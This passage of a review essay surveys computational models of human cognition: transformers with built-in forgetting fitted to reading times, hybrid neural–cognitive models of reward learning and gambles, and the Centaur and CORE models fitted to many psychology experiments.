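A transformer made to forget only after training has to work with a kind of input it never learned to handle. Clark and colleagues therefore compared adding a limit after training with including it from the start. They trained two-layer networks on about 2 billion tokens of the Pile, roughly the amount at which Oh and Schuler had found the best fit. The table shows the total improvement in log-likelihood across the same six data sets that Bu and colleagues later used.

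| Limit | Added after training | Present during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,149 |
| De Varda and Marelli's bias | 2,131 | 2,115 |
| ALiBi with four different slopes | 2,088 | 2,553 |

ALiBi raised the fit by 404 when it was used during training but lowered it by 61 when it was added afterwards. Thamma and Heilbron also had their limit in place throughout training and found that it made the fit worse, so when the limit is added can't explain why these two teams disagree.

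Clark and colleagues found that the mixture of slopes contributed to the gain. When all heads had the same slope, the best of seven settings reached only 2,288. The heads with steep slopes attended most to links between verbs and their subjects or objects, which are usually close together. Links between pronouns and the people they refer to can be longer, and the network relied more on a head with a gentler slope for these. Thamma and Heilbron gave all heads the same forgetting curve, so none could specialise in distant words.

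Thamma and Heilbron object that ALiBi is a poor model of human memory because its slopes are trainable and it forgets over longer distances than people do. But Clark and colleagues fixed the slopes before training, and two of their four heads forget faster than Thamma and Heilbron's networks at every distance in the table above. A stronger objection is that a mixture of four rates is hard to compare with a single human forgetting rate.

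The mixture doesn't fully resolve the conflict either. Bu and colleagues, including Clark, who co-wrote both papers, tested one setting that is nearly a repeat of the earlier experiment, with two layers, four heads and 2 billion tokens of the Pile. There, ALiBi with different slopes did worse than the ordinary transformer. The newer networks used a different transformer design and passed through the text ten times instead of once, and the new regression also accounted for how long the reader had spent on the previous word. Any of these changes could have removed the earlier gain.

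The gain may also have been less general than the total suggests. About 62% of it came from GECO, in which 14 people read one novel. On Dundee, the total rose by less than 2 units from 925. Clark and colleagues trained only one network of each kind, so they couldn't tell how much the result would vary with different starting weights. Their significance test pooled all the reading times, while Bu and colleagues used one that allowed the effect to differ between readers and texts. A gain that comes mainly from one novel is less likely to pass the newer test.

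### Better predictions of text

Some of these results may depend less on memory than on how well each network predicts text. Small networks are still in the range where those that predict text better also predict reading times better. Bu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.92 between a network's error on text and how well it fit reading times, and the network with the best fit in Clark and colleagues' experiments also had the lowest error on text. ALiBi could therefore have improved the fit by making the network a better language model, without making it more like a human reader.

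This could also explain the conflicting results for fixed windows. Kuribayashi and colleagues reported in 2022 that limiting language models' context improved their fit to English and Japanese reading times. If a model already predicts text better than readers do, taking away context may bring its predictions closer to theirs. A two-layer network probably predicts text worse than readers do, and a five-word window makes its predictions worse still.

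Thamma and Heilbron's result is the exception, because their forgetful networks predicted text better but human reading behaviour less accurately. The forgetting itself seems to have caused the drop in accuracy. Their significance test shows that new networks would probably give the same result on the same two sets of readers, but it doesn't show that the result would hold for other readers and texts.

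### Limiting what the network stores

All the limits so far affect how a network retrieves words it has stored perfectly. Xu, Dillon and Futrell (2026), in *Memory efficiency and resource-rational encoding in sentence processing*, limited the storage instead. They added noise to the transformer's internal codes and trained the network to predict the next word while restricting the total precision of those codes. The network therefore had to learn which information to store precisely. This improved its fit to human reading times, and its codes became more compressed and fell into clearer categories.

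The approach resembles the bottleneck of a beta-variational autoencoder, applied to sentences instead of pictures. It is compatible with the results of Bu and colleagues, who changed only the attention weights, but it suggests that people may differ from transformers more in how precisely they store words than in how far back they can look. Researchers have yet to test both kinds of limit on the same network, so the better result could still come from differences in training or in the reading data.

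### Sentences that strain memory

Ordinary stories may be a poor place to look for the effects of memory limits. Nusbaumer and colleagues measured how the distance between a subject and its verb affects reading time at the verb. In their own sentences, which deliberately varied this distance, a difference of one standard deviation slowed people by about 11 milliseconds. In Natural Stories and the UCL sentences, it changed reading time by only 1 to 5 milliseconds. A model that predicts such small effects correctly gains very little in a score averaged over every word.

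The strongest evidence that a memory limit improves predictions comes from difficult sentences. It uses lossy-context surprisal, an idea that Futrell, Gibson and Levy, in *Lossy-Context Surprisal*, introduced to combine theories of memory with theories of prediction. The reader remembers only parts of the sentence so far, c′, guesses what the whole of it, c, might have been, and predicts the next word from those guesses:

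$$\text{surprisal}(w)=-\log_2\sum_{c}P(w\mid c)\,P(c\mid c')$$

Suppose someone has read "The report that the doctor annoyed the patient" and has forgotten the word "that". The sentence could also have begun "The report by the doctor annoyed the patient", which needs no further verb. Suppose the reader gives the true version a probability of 0.4 and the false one 0.6, and that the probability of a verb coming next is 0.5 after the true version and 0.01 after the false one. The verb's total probability is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.206, so its surprisal is 2.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reader with perfect memory.

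If "fact" replaces "report" in the sentence, a reader who has forgotten "that" can easily restore it, because in English text "that" follows "the fact" about 70% of the time but "the report" only about 0.7% of the time. If the true version now has a probability of 0.9, the verb's surprisal is only 1.1 bits. The theory predicts that people will read the last verb faster after "fact" than after "report", although both sentences have the same structure.

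In *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022) built a working model of forgetting. It gives each of the last 20 words a probability of being remembered, based on the word and how far back it is. They chose these probabilities, without using reading times, to make Wikipedia text as predictable as possible while keeping no more than a set number of words on average. The model learned to keep recent and rare words. GPT-2 supplied the probabilities of the possible sentences and of the next word.

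They tested it on sentences with up to three pairs of nouns and verbs, such as "The report that the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted cured the patient was surprising". In the first experiment, 100 people read the sentences in the Maze task, choosing between two words at each step. The second used new sentences and 200 people. The table shows how each change affected the time people took at the last verb.

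| Change | First experiment | Second experiment | Model with memory loss | Perfect memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three noun–verb pairs instead of two | 217 ms slower | 337 ms slower | Slower | No clear slowdown |
| "Fact" instead of "report", with a nested clause | 166 ms faster | 105 ms faster | Faster | No effect |
| "Cured" instead of "annoyed" | Not tested | 96 ms faster | Faster | No effect |

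"Cured" helps by ruling out the false version of the sentence, since a report can annoy a patient but can't cure one. The model predicted the human pattern when it kept roughly 5 to 16 words on average, so the result didn't depend on one carefully chosen setting. It did depend on the kind of forgetting. When Hahn and colleagues made all 20 words equally easy to forget, the model missed the effect of an extra noun–verb pair. With a fixed window, it missed the advantage of "fact" over "report" in nested sentences.

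They added this limit to GPT-2 after training. Predictions had become worse when Clark and colleagues added ALiBi after training, but here GPT-2 received complete sentences that the reader might have in mind instead of a damaged memory. The model then averaged GPT-2's predictions over those sentences. None of the transformers that forget through their attention weights has a separate step for reconstructing what it has lost.

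Nusbaumer and colleagues show how much room for improvement there is on sentences like these. Their 475 participants took 490 milliseconds on average to read the main verb when it came straight after the subject. This rose to 512 milliseconds when a phrase such as "in the large orchestra" came in between, and to 583 when a clause such as "that the conductor followed" did. Both insertions had the same number of words, so distance alone can't explain why the clause slowed readers more.

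Across all the words in these sentences, every language model's surprisal correlated with reading times at 0.51 to 0.53, whether it was a simple word-count model or a transformer with 12 billion parameters. At a main verb four words after its subject, the correlation fell to 0.31 to 0.39 for neural networks and about 0.15 for word counts. The researchers used Natural Stories to convert surprisal into milliseconds. This worked for four models, which predicted delays of at most 2 milliseconds, while the actual delays were 14 to 93 milliseconds.

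When nine words separated the subject from the verb, the smallest version of Mamba had the best correlation, 0.41. Mamba is a type of network that keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every word instead of storing each word separately. The larger versions work in the same way but didn't share the advantage, so the result isn't clear support for a limited memory. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) reports that another number from inside Mamba, which controls how much the network updates its summary at each word, helped to predict reading times even when the regression already included GPT-2's surprisal.

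The human data don't fully support a simple account of forgetting either. People read the main verb about 30 milliseconds faster in sentences with two nested clauses of the "conductor followed" kind than in sentences with one. Hahn and colleagues, by contrast, had found that an extra level of nesting slowed readers by more than 200 milliseconds. The difference may come from the method, because in the Maze task people have to work out which word fits, but in self-paced reading they can press the key without having understood the sentence.

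Nusbaumer and colleagues did not test transformers with built-in forgetting. Thamma and Heilbron's pairs of networks would be well suited to a test on the sentences from Nusbaumer and colleagues' study, because the two networks in a pair differ only in memory. If the forgetful network predicted the delays at the main verb better but did worse on ordinary stories, the choice of text would explain much of the disagreement. If it did worse on both, this form of forgetting would be a poor model of the reader's memory.

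## Rewards and gambles: flexible networks against small cognitive models

Thamma and Heilbron started with a transformer that remembers everything in its context window and made it forget. Researchers who study how people learn from rewards usually start instead with a model that keeps only a single number for each option, then test whether a network with a richer memory predicts human behaviour better.

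### One running value per option

The standard model of reward learning is Q-learning. After every choice, it moves the chosen option's running value part of the way towards the reward:

$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(r-Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here Q is the value, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a slot machine has a value of 50, the learning rate is 0.3, and the machine pays 70. The reward is 20 points above the value, so the value rises by 0.3 × 20 = 6, to 56. The model then chooses its next machine at random, with higher probabilities for higher-valued machines.

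After updating the value, the model keeps no record of the 70. A machine with a value of 62 that pays 42 also ends up at 56, and from then on the model treats the two machines identically. The value summarises everything the machine has paid, giving less weight to older payouts. This looks like a plausible account of human memory, since few people could list the last 50 payouts of four machines, but most could say which machine has paid well lately.

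### Replacing parts of the model with networks

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this summary is enough. In the task, people chose between four options for 150 trials, and each option paid between 1 and 100 points. The payouts drifted, so an option that started well could become the worst. The data set has 617,871 choices by 862 people, each with their own sequences of payouts.

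The researchers first compared 48 variants of a model with running values. The best, which they call Best RL, has six adjustable numbers. Its values for unchosen options drift back towards a starting point, and it can favour or avoid repeating the last choice. An ordinary recurrent network, which can carry any information from one trial to the next, was at the other extreme.

Eckstein and colleagues then built three hybrid models, which keep part of Best RL's structure but replace its formulas with small neural networks. Each hybrid has one network for rewards and another for past choices, and adds their outputs. The researchers trained every model on the same 690 people and tested it on 86 others. The table shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the option a person chose. The researchers describe these scores as the percentage of choices predicted correctly,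 but their formula calculates this probability instead. Guessing scores 25%.

| Model | What determines an option's new value | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL | Its old value and the latest reward, by a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | The same two numbers, by any formula | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The values of the other options as well | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | The latest reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
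| Recurrent network | No separate values; all past rewards and choices together | 68.3% |

RL-ANN could have learned any rule for combining the old value with the new reward, but it learned nearly the same rule as Best RL and predicted no better. Best RL's formula was therefore not limiting its predictions. Prediction improved only when a model could use more information about the past than one number per option.

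### What people remember

Memory-ANN matched the recurrent network, so the researchers examined what its memory contained. Some parts reflected only the last few rewards, while others reflected the whole history, which could indicate whether the game's rewards were generally high or low. When the researchers gave the model different histories followed by the same new reward, it valued that reward differently, and the difference took up to several dozen trials to disappear.

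Some patterns in people's choices were also the opposite of what a running average predicts. Suppose one machine pays 40 and then 60, while another pays 80 and then 60. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.3, the first machine ends at 50.9 and the second at 59.3, so the standard model is more likely to stay with the second. People were more likely to stay when the rewards had risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN reproduced this pattern when they played by themselves, but RL-ANN and Best RL did the opposite.

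People also chose the same option many times in a row, 6.9 on average, and sometimes tried all four options in turn. Memory-ANN's runs averaged 7.5 choices, which was not reliably different from people's, while RL-ANN's averaged 4.5.

A representation can therefore look human and still be more limited than people are. Storing one running value per option makes sense for a mind with little memory, but it discards information that people evidently use. Memory-ANN also has restrictions, such as keeping rewards and choices in separate memories. Removing them did not improve its predictions, so they may be closer to human limits.

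Differences between people could also explain part of the gap. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one version of each model to everyone, so Best RL had the same learning rate for all participants. A network with memory can detect from someone's earlier choices that they switch a lot, and adjust its predictions. The researchers concluded from further analyses that these differences don't account for the main results, but they accept that the differences may have contributed.

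### The Horizon Task

A network can also help test whether choices that look random really are. In the Horizon Task, people play short games with two slot machines. The experimenter fixes the first four choices, so the player sees either two payouts from each machine or three from one and one from the other. The player then gets either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six choices, because the player can use what they learn in later choices.

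Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, combined data from 1,392 people and 169,376 games, and predicted the first free choice in each. Their cognitive baseline was

$$p(\text{choose A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta R+\alpha\Delta I+B)/\eta}}$$

where ΔR is how much more A has paid on average than the other machine, and ΔI is 1 if the player knows less about A, −1 if they know more and 0 if they know the same amount. The bonus for information is α, B is a preference for the left or right, and η is noise. Suppose A has paid 50 in one play and the other machine has averaged 54 in three. With an information bonus of 6 and no side preference, A is ahead by 2. At a noise level of 8 the model picks A 56% of the time, and at a noise level of 2 it picks A 73% of the time.

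Luo and colleagues measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that uses only how often people choose the right-hand machine and 1 for perfect prediction. The baseline scored 0.217, and seven neural networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. These scores are for held-out games but not for new people, because the networks had trained on other games by the same players and received each player's identity as an input.

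The networks' advantage came mostly from learning how individuals differ. Without information about each person's identity, they predicted 81.1% of choices correctly in short games and 73.1% in long ones, compared with 80.7% and 73.2% for a baseline fitted to everyone together. With that information, they reached 81.9% and 75.9%, compared with 79.9% and 73.7% for baselines fitted to each person.

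The gain in pseudo-R² is also large for such a small gain in accuracy. Luo and colleagues appear to have used the individually fitted baseline for this comparison, with only about 49 training games per person for each game length. A model fitted to so few choices can become overconfident, and log scores penalise confident mistakes heavily. A baseline that also used the whole group's data to estimate each person's parameters might have narrowed the gap.

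The weakest of the seven networks, at 0.312, had only two memory units, yet it achieved more than half of the best network's gain over the baseline.

People's choices are less predictable in long games than in short ones. The study's main question was whether this comes from deliberate randomness, as in the baseline model, or from a hidden pattern. If there were a hidden pattern, the networks should have made long games nearly as predictable as short ones. Instead, the gap in predictability was 6.0 percentage points for the networks that knew the players' identities, almost the same as the 6.1 for the individually fitted baselines. Some of the noise in the small model may therefore be a fair description of people, although Luo and colleagues note that unmeasured causes, such as boredom or where someone was looking, would also look like noise.

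### Larger networks and human exploration

The networks described so far learned from human choices. *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* instead trained networks only to earn rewards, then compared their behaviour with that of 31 people. The study trained 30 networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 576 memory units, on a task with four options whose rewards drifted over time.

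The researchers fitted the same cognitive model to networks and people to describe how each explored. The model adds a bonus to an option's value for every point of uncertainty about it. The bonus averaged 1.48 in people, so an option whose value was uncertain by 5 points looked about 7 points better. Only the largest networks had a bonus clearly above zero, at 0.80. More capacity therefore made the networks explore more like people, by favouring options whose values were more uncertain.

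But the networks still repeated their choices more than people, who switched options on 29% of trials. The smallest networks switched on 15% and the largest on 12.9%, so the larger networks were slightly less like people in this respect. In the cognitive model, the bonus for repeating a choice was worth up to about 16 points for the largest networks and 11 for people. Theories of policy complexity predict that an agent with more capacity will repeat itself less, but this bonus stayed roughly constant as the networks grew.

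People gained nothing from the extra switching, since the largest networks earned at least as much. The researchers suggest that people may have been curious or looking for a pattern that wasn't there. If so, changing the memory size of a network trained only to maximise reward would not make it switch as people do. The networks had trained on payouts that drifted faster than those in the test, and the study did not score them on predicting individual choices.

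### Starting a network from a theory of gambles

In these tasks people learn from experience, but economists more often study gambles whose payouts and probabilities people can read, such as a choice between a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $25. Small data sets long limited efforts to predict these choices. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced a larger one, choices13k, with 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs of gambles. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

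About 16 people chose between the two gambles in each pair, and a model has to predict what share of choices went to each gamble. The score is the squared error, multiplied here by 100, so lower is better and a model that is always off by 10 percentage points scores 1.

Bourgin and colleagues also proposed a way to put psychological theory into a neural network. They used BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model in which people compare two gambles by their average payouts and by imagining possible outcomes. The imagined outcomes are sometimes biased, as when a person treats all outcomes as equally likely or expects the worst. The researchers generated about 100,000 new pairs of gambles, calculated BEAST's prediction for each, and trained a network to make the same predictions. They then fine-tuned the network on human choices.

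On a small set of laboratory data from a 2015 prediction competition, an ordinary network trained on human choices alone had an error of 7.39. BEAST had an error of 0.99, and the network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.53. With choices13k, Bourgin and colleagues set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained the networks on different shares of the rest.

| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in error from starting with BEAST |
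|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.002 |

With about 104 problems, the network that started from scratch had an error of 3.9, a typical miss of about 20 percentage points. The one that started from BEAST had an error of 1.6, or about 13 points. With all the data, both missed by about 9.7 points. This fits the argument from scarce data. Sixteen people give only a rough estimate of what everyone would choose, so the two networks may also have converged because both were close to the noise ceiling.

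Results from reward learning are similar. The recurrent network's lead over Best RL grew when Eckstein and colleagues gave the models more training data. In the Horizon Task, Luo and colleagues also ran an analysis using only each person's first game, which left roughly 1,100 games for training. With this smaller dataset, the three-parameter baseline was more accurate than the networks were on average, at 88.1% against 82.8% in short games and 76.7% against 75.3% in long ones. However, there were only about 140 test games, so these gaps could be due to chance.

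BEAST assumes that people use a kind of mental shortcut, imagining possible outcomes, but it does not cap their memory or attention. The results show that a good theory can substitute for data. A human-like limit could do the same only if it captured behaviour as well as BEAST does.

### Theory as an input

A modeller can also give a theory's prediction to a machine-learning system as one more input. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a second competition, held in 2018, in which twenty teams had 210 gamble problems to train on and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. The winning entry, by Bourgin and four colleagues, used BEAST's predictions, along with features based on its separate mechanisms, as inputs to a method that combines many small decision trees.

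The organisers scored each entry by the number of people whose choices a researcher would have to average to predict the next person better than the entry did. The winner scored 23.7. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, so machine learning added little. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with 15.2.

The choice of theory also mattered. Plonsky and colleagues gave a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, the predictions of different theories for gambles without feedback. Its error was 0.92 with BEAST as an input and 1.90 with the best version of cumulative prospect theory. Each combination was only slightly better than the theory alone, which suggests that this amount of data could refine a theory but not fix a poor one.

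In a later abstract of *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues report that the winning model, now named BEAST-GB, outperforms deep neural networks on large data sets. The journal version (2025) concludes that theory can help when data are plentiful, even where it predicts poorly by itself.

This seems to conflict with the choices13k result, where the advantage disappeared, but the two methods use theory differently. A network first trained on BEAST's predictions can overwrite what it learned from them as it trains on more human choices, whereas a model that takes BEAST's prediction as an input still receives it for every new gamble.

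### The peculiarities of choices13k

A network trained on a large data set can learn habits specific to that data set's participants. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained networks on either choices13k or the 2015 laboratory data, which were collected at two Israeli universities, and tested them on both. The table shows the errors on test problems, again multiplied by 100.

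| Model | Laboratory choices | Online choices (choices13k) |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST alone | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network started from BEAST, trained on laboratory data | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Network trained on choices13k from scratch | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| Network started from BEAST, trained on choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |

Each network did well on the kind of participants it had trained on and badly on the other kind. The networks trained on the thousands of problems in choices13k predicted laboratory choices worse than BEAST did with no further training, though BEAST had an advantage because its developers worked with laboratory data of this kind. Starting from BEAST also reduced the error on laboratory choices from 1.94 to 1.38. Built-in theory can therefore help predict the choices of a new group of people even when there is plenty of data from another group.

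Thomas and colleagues traced much of the difference to gambles where one option is better by any standard because, for every possible amount, it offers at least as good a chance of getting that much or more. In the laboratory, the share of people choosing the better option was between 84% and 100% for 95% of these gambles. The corresponding range in choices13k was 62% to 97%. The online choices were closer to 50/50, which would be expected if some participants were not paying attention.

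To test this, the researchers added two kinds of noise to the network trained on laboratory data. They assumed that some online participants guessed and that the others were less decisive than the laboratory participants. In the best fit to choices13k, 27.6% of participants guessed, and the others' log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing an option) were 0.62 times those predicted by the laboratory network. Suppose that network predicts that 95% will take the better gamble. The less decisive participants would then take it 86% of the time, and including the guessers lowers the total to 76%.

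This reduced the laboratory network's error on the online test problems from 2.77 to 1.53, closing more than half of the gap to the networks trained on choices13k. Thomas and colleagues point out that shrinking the log-odds is equivalent to limiting how precisely people compute a decision. A simple human limit with two adjustable numbers thus produced much of the improvement gained by retraining on thousands of gambles. But the same noise raised the error on laboratory choices from 0.53 to 1.43, so this limit describes only the people in the online experiment.

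### Imitating a Bayesian model first

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, extended the idea of starting from a theory to tasks in which people learn concepts. A Bayesian model of these tasks gives each possible rule a starting probability and updates it as examples come in. The researchers generated many artificial tasks from the model and trained a transformer with 30 million parameters to predict the answers. They then fine-tuned it on human responses and kept the version that best predicted a separate set of responses, so that it departs from the theory only as far as the data justify.

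In one task, a hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100, and people judge which other numbers it might produce. Suppose it has produced 66 and 78. If the program picks at random from the numbers its rule allows, the chance of these two is (1/16)² under "multiples of 6", which allows 16 numbers, and (1/50)² under "even numbers", which allows 50. The pair is therefore about 10 times as likely under the first rule, and the Bayesian model accordingly gave "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People mostly missed the multiples of 6, and after fine-tuning, the network's answers corresponded to a weight of 0.46 on "even numbers".

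The researchers compared the full method with each of its stages alone. The table gives log-likelihoods on held-out human responses.

| Task | Bayesian model | Imitation only | Human data only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number rules | −31,333 | −31,436 | −31,465 | −28,158 |
| Logical rules | −79,023 | −77,250 | −106,926 | −69,424 |
| Sorting objects by shape, colour and size | −5,554 | −5,601 | −5,925 | −5,261 |
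| Instructions in an invented language | – | −466 | −1,654 | −344 |

The network trained only on human data came last in every task, but it was a weak comparison because there were few responses for training 30 million parameters from scratch. The invented-language task had data from only 166 people. Lake and colleagues say that researchers with a very large data set can skip the imitation stage.

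Some of the gain also came from fitting to human responses. For the number rules, the researchers fitted the Bayesian model itself to those responses, giving it more than 500,000 adjustable parameters. Its score rose to −28,737, an improvement about four-fifths as large as the full method's.

In the task with logical rules, fine-tuning on people's responses made the network favour simpler rules. The rules that best described its answers used 2.2 fewer operations on average. One would expect this if people compress what they learn, as in Zhou and colleagues' melody study, but the Bayesian models had no memory limit that could explain it. Lake and colleagues suggest training networks on rival Bayesian models and then fine-tuning them on the same responses. If one of the rivals had a human-like memory limit, researchers could test whether that limit reduces the amount of human data a network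 needs.

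## One model for many experiments: Centaur and CORE

Lake and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their tasks. Centaur and CORE are each a single model fitted to more than a hundred experiments at once, including ones on slot machines, gambles and category learning. Centaur has 70 billion parameters and no added limit to make it resemble a person, while CORE has 452,608 parameters and a small memory that fades. When Binz and Schulz compared the two in October 2026, CORE predicted people's choices better, but it had several advantages in the comparison.

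### How Centaur learned from 160 experiments

The researchers who built Centaur first turned 160 experiments into text by hand. Each transcript in this collection, Psych-101, follows one participant through a whole session. In a gardening game, for example, the transcript gives the rules, describes each tree, and records the key the participant pressed and the points they earned. According to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the collection contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

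The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model that Meta had trained on ordinary text. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added a small correction, known as a low-rank adapter, to its layers:

$$Y=XW+\alpha XL_1L_2$$

Here X is the layer's input, Y is its output, and W is its fixed table of numbers. Training adjusts only the two thin tables, $L_1$ and $L_2$, and α scales their effect. If a layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W holds about 67 million numbers. The team chose a rank of 8, which is the width of the thin tables, so $L_1$ and $L_2$ together hold 131,072. Training increased the probability that the model assigned to each person's responses and ignored its predictions for the rest of the text.

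The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per response, so lower is better. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar planning task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
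| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had one to compare against. But each cognitive model had to use the same parameter values for every participant, which put it at a disadvantage. The cognitive model in the slot-machine row was especially weak. Its parameter values came from a game with two options, and its score of 0.98 is only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from guessing at random among three options.

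### Patterns in the sequence of choices

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's choices that appear whatever the task. For example, someone who has pressed the left key five times in a row will often press it again. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat cognitive models even without a description of the task. In other tasks, removing the history of choices made Centaur do worse than the cognitive models.

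Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the transcripts of the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. When they kept only the choices, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four. Centaur beat those models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding removed just the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't understand instructions.

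The false order is a questionable test, though, because the rest of the transcript showed a person pressing other keys as well. A model would predict that person better by ignoring the order. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original transcript than with any of the altered ones, so it used some of what Liu and Ding removed.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They fine-tuned fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101 and removed information from the transcripts in stages. For eight of these models and 27 experiments, they calculated how much of the advantage over guessing remained:

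$$R=\frac{\ln k-L_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where k is the number of options and L is the average negative log-likelihood. Suppose there are two options, so guessing scores 0.69, and a model scores 0.49 with the full transcript. If R is 0.84 after a change, the model keeps 0.17 of its 0.20 advantage. If R is negative, it predicts worse than guessing.

| What the model received | R |
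|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders such as "a shape" and "some points" for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Choices only, with the available keys | −0.26 |

The models depended little on the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but heavily on what people had seen and won. This is good evidence against the claim that such models only continue a pattern of key presses. The evidence is weaker because Oh and Gobet did not test Centaur itself, and because their models had learned from complete transcripts. A model trained only on choices might predict much better from choices than these models did.

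Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects and every trial was independent. It did change the predictions in a task where people chose between money now and money later, as it should, because each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

### Centaur without human choices to follow

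A model that uses the right information may still behave unlike a person when it acts by itself. Namazova and colleagues, who found that Centaur did badly on a slot-machine reversal test, also had it play the Horizon Task. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a simple reward-learning model did. But people explore more when they have six free choices than when they have one, and Centaur didn't when it played. It also made more errors than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. A model designed for that test predicted people better and played more like them.

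This result and the Centaur team's report of human-like play on the Horizon Task seem to conflict, but they rest on different comparisons. In the team's simulations, Centaur averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and gave the less familiar machine a bonus similar to the one people gave it. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine as each game went on. A player can earn a human-like total without improving at the same points in the game as people do.

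*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (O'Grady, 2025), a news story in Science, reports that several cognitive scientists doubt that Centaur works as a human mind does. One of them, Jeffrey Bowers, tested it with colleagues and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. It would also "respond" in one millisecond when prompted to. A cap on working memory would have prevented it from recalling 256 digits, without more training data. These tests are a point in favour of built-in limits, but they don't show that such a cap would improve Centaur's predictions in other tasks.

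The Centaur team defends the model partly by pointing to its success outside its training data. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), they tested it on Psych-201, a larger collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Fine-tuning improved Centaur's predictions even on tasks it had not trained on, with an average Cohen's d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This is hard to explain if Centaur learned only the peculiarities of its training experiments. But it may still have learned general habits, such as people's tendency to repeat their choices, which would help it predict behaviour in new experiments too.

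### What a larger model adds

Oh and Gobet's models had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Size made little difference for experiments in the training data. In one model family, increasing the size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters improved the average score by 0.019, while fine-tuning the smallest model improved it by 0.203. With a larger adapter (rank 32), the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched Oh and Gobet's own reproduction of Centaur.

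Model size mattered much more in 18 new experiments from Psych-201. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on the familiar experiments, and between 0.788 and 1.033 on the new ones. The largest model in each family did best. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat a 14-billion-parameter model that had never trained on Psych-101. The knowledge and capacity of a large language model therefore seem to help predict behaviour in new situations. Oh and Gobet didn't include a model with human-like limits, so a small model with the right limit might also transfer well.

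Oh and Gobet suggest that their models can estimate the noise ceiling for experiments like those in Psych-101, because the models' scores on those experiments are so close together. Each doubling of the training data also brought a smaller gain. But all fourteen models are transformers trained in the same way, so they may all have missed the same patterns. Oh and Gobet accept that the limit could lie in the training method rather than the data.

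Binz and colleagues found that newer base models in the Qwen family, which have learned only to predict text, predicted responses in Psych-201 better than older ones. Further training to follow instructions made the predictions worse, and the average drop in fit grew from d = 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. They suggest that base models may capture human shortcuts and biases, which training for correct answers then overwrites. Better text prediction therefore didn't reduce the fit to these experiments, although it did reduce the fit to reading times.

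### How CORE works

Binz and Schulz took the opposite approach with CORE (COntextual Retrieval and Encoding), a small network built from established ideas about memory and learning. CORE started with no knowledge of language or the world and learned from the Psych-201 experiments in which people answered by pressing buttons. It processes a transcript in order, as follows.

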